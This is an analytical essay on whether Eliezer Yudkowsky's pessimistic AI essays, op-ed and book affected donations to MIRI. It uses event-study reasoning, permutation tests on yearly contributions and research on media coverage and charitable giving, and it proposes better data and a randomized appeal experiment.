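A yearly total can obscure a cause that the times of individual gifts would make obvious. On 3 December 2019, Facebook offered to match donations to charities, and its $7 million ran out within 14 seconds. MIRI raised 20% of that month's fundraiser total in one minute. Its tax return includes those gifts only as part of a $4.5 million total for the year, which was 18% lower than the year before.

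An event study also needs an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, and for MIRI in 2022 there are several reasonable ones:

| Basis for the estimate | Expected in 2022 | Apparent effect of the essays |
|---|---|---|
| Same as 2021 | $25.8 million | −$24.2 million |
| Average of 2017–2020 | $5.9 million | −$4.3 million |
| Median of 2010–2021 | $1.9 million | −$0.3 million |
| 2021 without the identified large gifts | $0.9–1.5 million | +$0.1 million to +$0.7 million |

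Kothari and Warner call this the joint-test problem, because every event study tests the event's effect and the estimate of normal behaviour together. For shares, which normally return about 0.05% a day, the estimate hardly matters over a single day, but over a year it can determine the result. Here, even whether the essays seem to have helped or hurt depends on the estimate.

### A permutation test

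A permutation test avoids some of these choices. It measures how often randomly chosen event years would give a result at least as extreme as the observed one.

A standard significance test would be worse with so few events. *Inference with few treated units* (Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich, 2025) reports a simulation in which one unit received a treatment that had no effect and was compared with 100 others. A common test that should wrongly detect an effect 5% of the time did so 84% of the time.

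The table shows how contributions to MIRI changed each year, using the totals on ProPublica and the 2025 audit. The last column leaves out the identified large gifts and uses the corrected figure for 2017. Its ranges reflect uncertainty about how Open Philanthropy split its 2020 grant.

| Year | All contributions | Without identified large gifts |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | −12% | −12% |
| 2012 | +51% | +51% |
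| 2013 | +32% | +32% |
| 2014 | −7% | −7% |
| 2015 | +28% | +28% |
| 2016 | +44% | +12% |
| 2017 | +157% | +44% |
| 2018 | −6% | +67% |
| 2019 | −18% | −60% |
| 2020 | +68% | +59% to +90% |
| 2021 | +238% | −71% to −46% |
| 2022 | −94% | +10% to +73% |
| 2023 | −25% | −25% |
| 2024 | −50% | −50% |
| 2025 | +284% | +284% |

For all contributions, the three lowest changes were in 2022, 2024 and 2023. Yudkowsky published the essays and the op-ed in two of those years. There are 15 × 14 ÷ 2 = 105 ways to pick two years out of fifteen, and three of those pairs include only the three lowest years. The probability that two years picked at random would both be among the three lowest is 3/105, or 2.9%.

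Contributions were almost certain to fall steeply in 2022, after the two huge gifts of May 2021, whatever Yudkowsky wrote. This is the main reason it would be a mistake to report the result as evidence that pessimism repels donors, even though it is below the 5% threshold researchers often use for statistical significance.

A permutation test assumes that each change could equally well have happened in any year. Alvarez and colleagues explain that shuffling results over time is valid only if the years are interchangeable, or at least if their ups and downs follow a stable pattern and are only weakly linked to each other. MIRI's yearly changes aren't interchangeable, since a huge one-off gift produces a big rise and then a big fall.

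The result disappears without the identified large gifts. The change in 2022 goes from the lowest of the fifteen to somewhere between the seventh and thirteenth lowest, and the change in 2023 is the fourth lowest. If 2022 ranks seventh, the comparison is with the chance that two randomly chosen years would both be among the seven lowest, which is 20%. If it ranks thirteenth, the chance that both would be among the thirteen lowest is 74%.

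Two smaller problems also raise the probability. First, MIRI's critics predicted that alarm would raise donations, so a fair test has to count surprising rises as well as surprising falls. Including the chance that both years would be among the three highest doubles the probability to 5.7%. Second, the essays and the op-ed came out in consecutive years, and low years tend to occur together. Of the 14 pairs of consecutive years, two lie entirely within the lowest three, which makes the probability 14%.

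With so few years, we can't answer some questions clearly, however large the effect. The rise in 2025, when the book came out, was the largest of the fifteen, but a year picked at random would have a 1/15 chance, or 6.7%, of being the one with the largest rise. That chance would be the same if contributions had risen a thousandfold.

Comparing MIRI with other charities has the same limit. Alvarez and colleagues note that a permutation test on one affected unit needs about 20 unaffected units to reach the 5% level. With five other AI safety groups, the lowest possible p-value is 1/6, or 17%, even if all five had complete records.

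Yearly returns can still be informative when there are enough charities. In *The Intensive Margin of Altruism*, Jaimovich (2024) used them to find that donations to health charities in England and Wales rose significantly more during the Covid-19 pandemic in areas with high death rates than in less affected areas. That comparison works because the pandemic affected many charities to different degrees. MIRI's publications don't allow a similar comparison.

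### News and donations at other charities

Publicity can raise donations. *Media Coverage and Charitable Giving After the 2004 Tsunami* (Brown and Minty, 2006) compared daily online donations to eight US relief agencies in the 100 days after the Indian Ocean tsunami with the minutes that the three main evening news programmes spent on the disaster. Each extra minute raised that day's donations by 13.2% of an agency's daily average. An extra 700-word article in the *New York Times* or the *Wall Street Journal* raised them by 18.2%.

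Brown and Minty allowed for donors losing interest over time and for a tax deadline at the end of January, which by itself more than tripled donations for a day. Something else, such as the agencies' own advertising, could also have been driving both the coverage and the gifts. To check, they looked at changes in tsunami coverage that came from news about the Iraq war, which took up airtime but had no obvious connection to tsunami donations, and the estimate barely changed.

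The effect varied widely around this average, though. Television coverage had no detectable effect on two of the eight agencies, and one seems to have received slightly less when coverage increased. Publicity for a charity's own cause can therefore reduce its donations, perhaps because its usual donors switch to a better-known group.

The type of story also matters. Brown and Wong's *Does the Type of News Coverage Influence Donations to Disaster Relief?* found that reports of events increased same-day donations after the 2008 cyclone in Myanmar, but human-interest stories and stories about institutions had no discernible effect. An essay arguing that AI will kill everyone is even less like a report of a disaster that has just happened than those stories are, so its effect on donations may be smaller.

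*Are Political and Charitable Giving Substitutes?* (Yildirim, Simonov and colleagues, 2020) found that donations to the American Red Cross rose by 34.9% in the six weeks after major disasters abroad, while political donations fell by 18.8% over the same weeks.

*Lift and Shift* (Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm, 2017) followed more than 100,000 British donors through six national disaster appeals. Donations to the charities running the appeals were 381% above normal in the first five weeks and about 70% above normal over twenty weeks. According to the published version, lower giving later did not offset the increase.

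Scharf and colleagues found no significant rise in donations on the date of the disaster or in the two weeks before the appeal began. Most people seem to have given when a charity asked them to, even though the disaster was already in the news. This fits MIRI's experience in 2025, when the book brought in little before the December appeal.

Ordinary public interest has a much weaker effect. Perroni, Scharf and colleagues (2021), in *Online Salience and Charitable Giving*, matched text-message donations in the UK with weekly Google searches for words in the charities' mission statements. By their main estimate, a typical rise in searches of about 6% went with roughly 2% more donations. More searches for other causes went with fewer donations, so a surge of interest in AI could reduce donations to charities that work on something else.

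### Would an effect that size show up?

The increases look large over a few weeks but much smaller over a year. The table applies them to $1.6 million, MIRI's median yearly contributions. For Brown and Minty, it assumes thirty extra minutes of evening news in total.

| Study | Increase | Share of a year's giving | For MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and Minty | 13.2% of a day's giving per minute | 1% | $17,000 |
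| Yildirim and colleagues | 35% for six weeks | 4% | $64,000 |
| Scharf and colleagues | about 70% for twenty weeks | 27% | $440,000 |

These figures are based on the assumption that donors would otherwise give evenly through the year. MIRI's donors often wait until December, so a percentage increase in April would add fewer dollars than the table shows.

MIRI's income typically changes by 44% from one year to the next, or about $700,000, so even the largest of these effects would not stand out. The comparison is also generous to Yudkowsky's essays, because they did not ask for money. The British appeals did, on national television and radio, and banks and telephone companies helped to collect it.

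The permutation test would also miss an effect of this size. Suppose the essays raised MIRI's contributions by 27% in 2022 and the op-ed did the same in 2023. Without them, contributions would have fallen by 95% in 2022 instead of 94%, and still by 25% in 2023. The same three years would be the lowest, so the test would still give 2.9%. A result that looks like evidence against pessimism is therefore compatible with pessimism having raised contributions by 27%.

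The 2023 rise in MIRI's income would have been the largest of the fifteen only if MIRI had received more than $6.1 million that year, about five times what it did receive.

### Few donors, coinciding causes and delays

A change in one donor's giving can offset the public's entire response to the op-ed. If 200 strangers had read it and given $100 each, MIRI would have received $20,000, less than 2% of its 2023 contributions. One supporter who gave $20,000 in 2022 and nothing in 2023 would cancel that gain. Many of MIRI's donors give enough to matter at this scale. According to MIRI, about 50 of the roughly 350 people who gave to its December 2025 appeal gave about $5,000 or more.

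Causes that coincide are a harder problem. In 2022 and 2023, MIRI ran no fundraisers, cryptocurrency prices crashed and recovered, FTX collapsed, and OpenAI released GPT-4. Fifteen yearly figures aren't enough to estimate the effect of each.

Disaster researchers can sometimes get around this problem. Eisensee and Strömberg's *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* examined about 5,000 disasters and found that US government relief depended partly on whether other big news, such as the Olympic Games, was happening at the same time. The Olympics have nothing to do with how badly the victims need help, so the difference must come from the news coverage. A similar test for MIRI would compare warnings published on quiet news days with warnings that bigger stories crowded out, but four publications are far too few for that.

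Allowing for a delay gives an analyst more choices than so few figures can support. If donors take a year to react, the relevant years are 2023 and 2024, which are also both among the three lowest. Leaving out the large gifts raises the probability only to 5.7%, so this version of the test is the most favorable to the view that pessimism repels donors. But if donors take two years, the relevant years are 2024 and 2025, which include the largest rise on record.

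The result depends just as much on which events are counted. If the book's year is added to 2022 and 2023, the average rank is 6.3, where rank 1 is the lowest change and chance would give an average of 8. About 27% of random sets of three years have an average that low or lower. The fall therefore looks significant when only the 2022 essays and the op-ed are counted, but not when the book is included.

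An analyst could easily try four sets of events, three possible delays and three versions of the income series, which makes 36 tests. Even if the publications had no effect, valid tests at the 5% level would give about two significant results on average.

The remedy is to choose the events, the delay and the series before seeing the figures. It's too late to do this for 2022 to 2025, but anyone could still do it for 2026, because MIRI won't publish that year's accounts until late 2027.

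### What data would do better?

MIRI already has most of the information that would help, and could publish it without naming anyone:

- Monthly or weekly gifts would show whether donations jumped after a publication and then faded. Each month would need comparing with the same month in other years, since a normal December would look like a triumph next to a normal April. Separate totals for small gifts would keep one large donor from hiding everyone else.

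- Donor counts would measure the public's response better than dollars do, because a millionaire and a student each count once. The number of people who stopped giving would be equally useful, since a frightening essay could attract some donors and drive away others.

- First-time donors by week would be the most sensitive measure. Outside the December 2025 appeal, MIRI seems to have gained only about 81 new donors between November 2021 and April 2026, or roughly two every six weeks. If they arrived independently and at a steady rate, six or more would turn up in a given six-week period only about 2% of the time. Six strangers giving $20 each just after the op-ed would therefore be better evidence than anything in the tax returns.

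- Dated grant decisions would show whether funders changed their minds before or after a publication. The dates should cover the evaluation as well as the announcement, and the records should include rejected applications and the amounts that MIRI requested.

- Surveys could ask donors for their reasons. Chapman, Hornsey and colleagues (2022), in *International media coverage promotes donations to a climate disaster*, surveyed 949 Australians about the 2019–20 bushfires and found that people thought news coverage had strongly influenced how much they gave. People can be wrong about their own motives, though, and a survey of current donors would miss anyone whom the essays put off. MIRI would need to ask former donors too.

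MIRI could also run an experiment with its next appeal by dividing its mailing list at random, sending one half a bleak message and the other a more hopeful one, and comparing how many people in each half give. Both halves would face the same cryptocurrency prices, news and tax deadline, so a large enough difference would have to come from the message.
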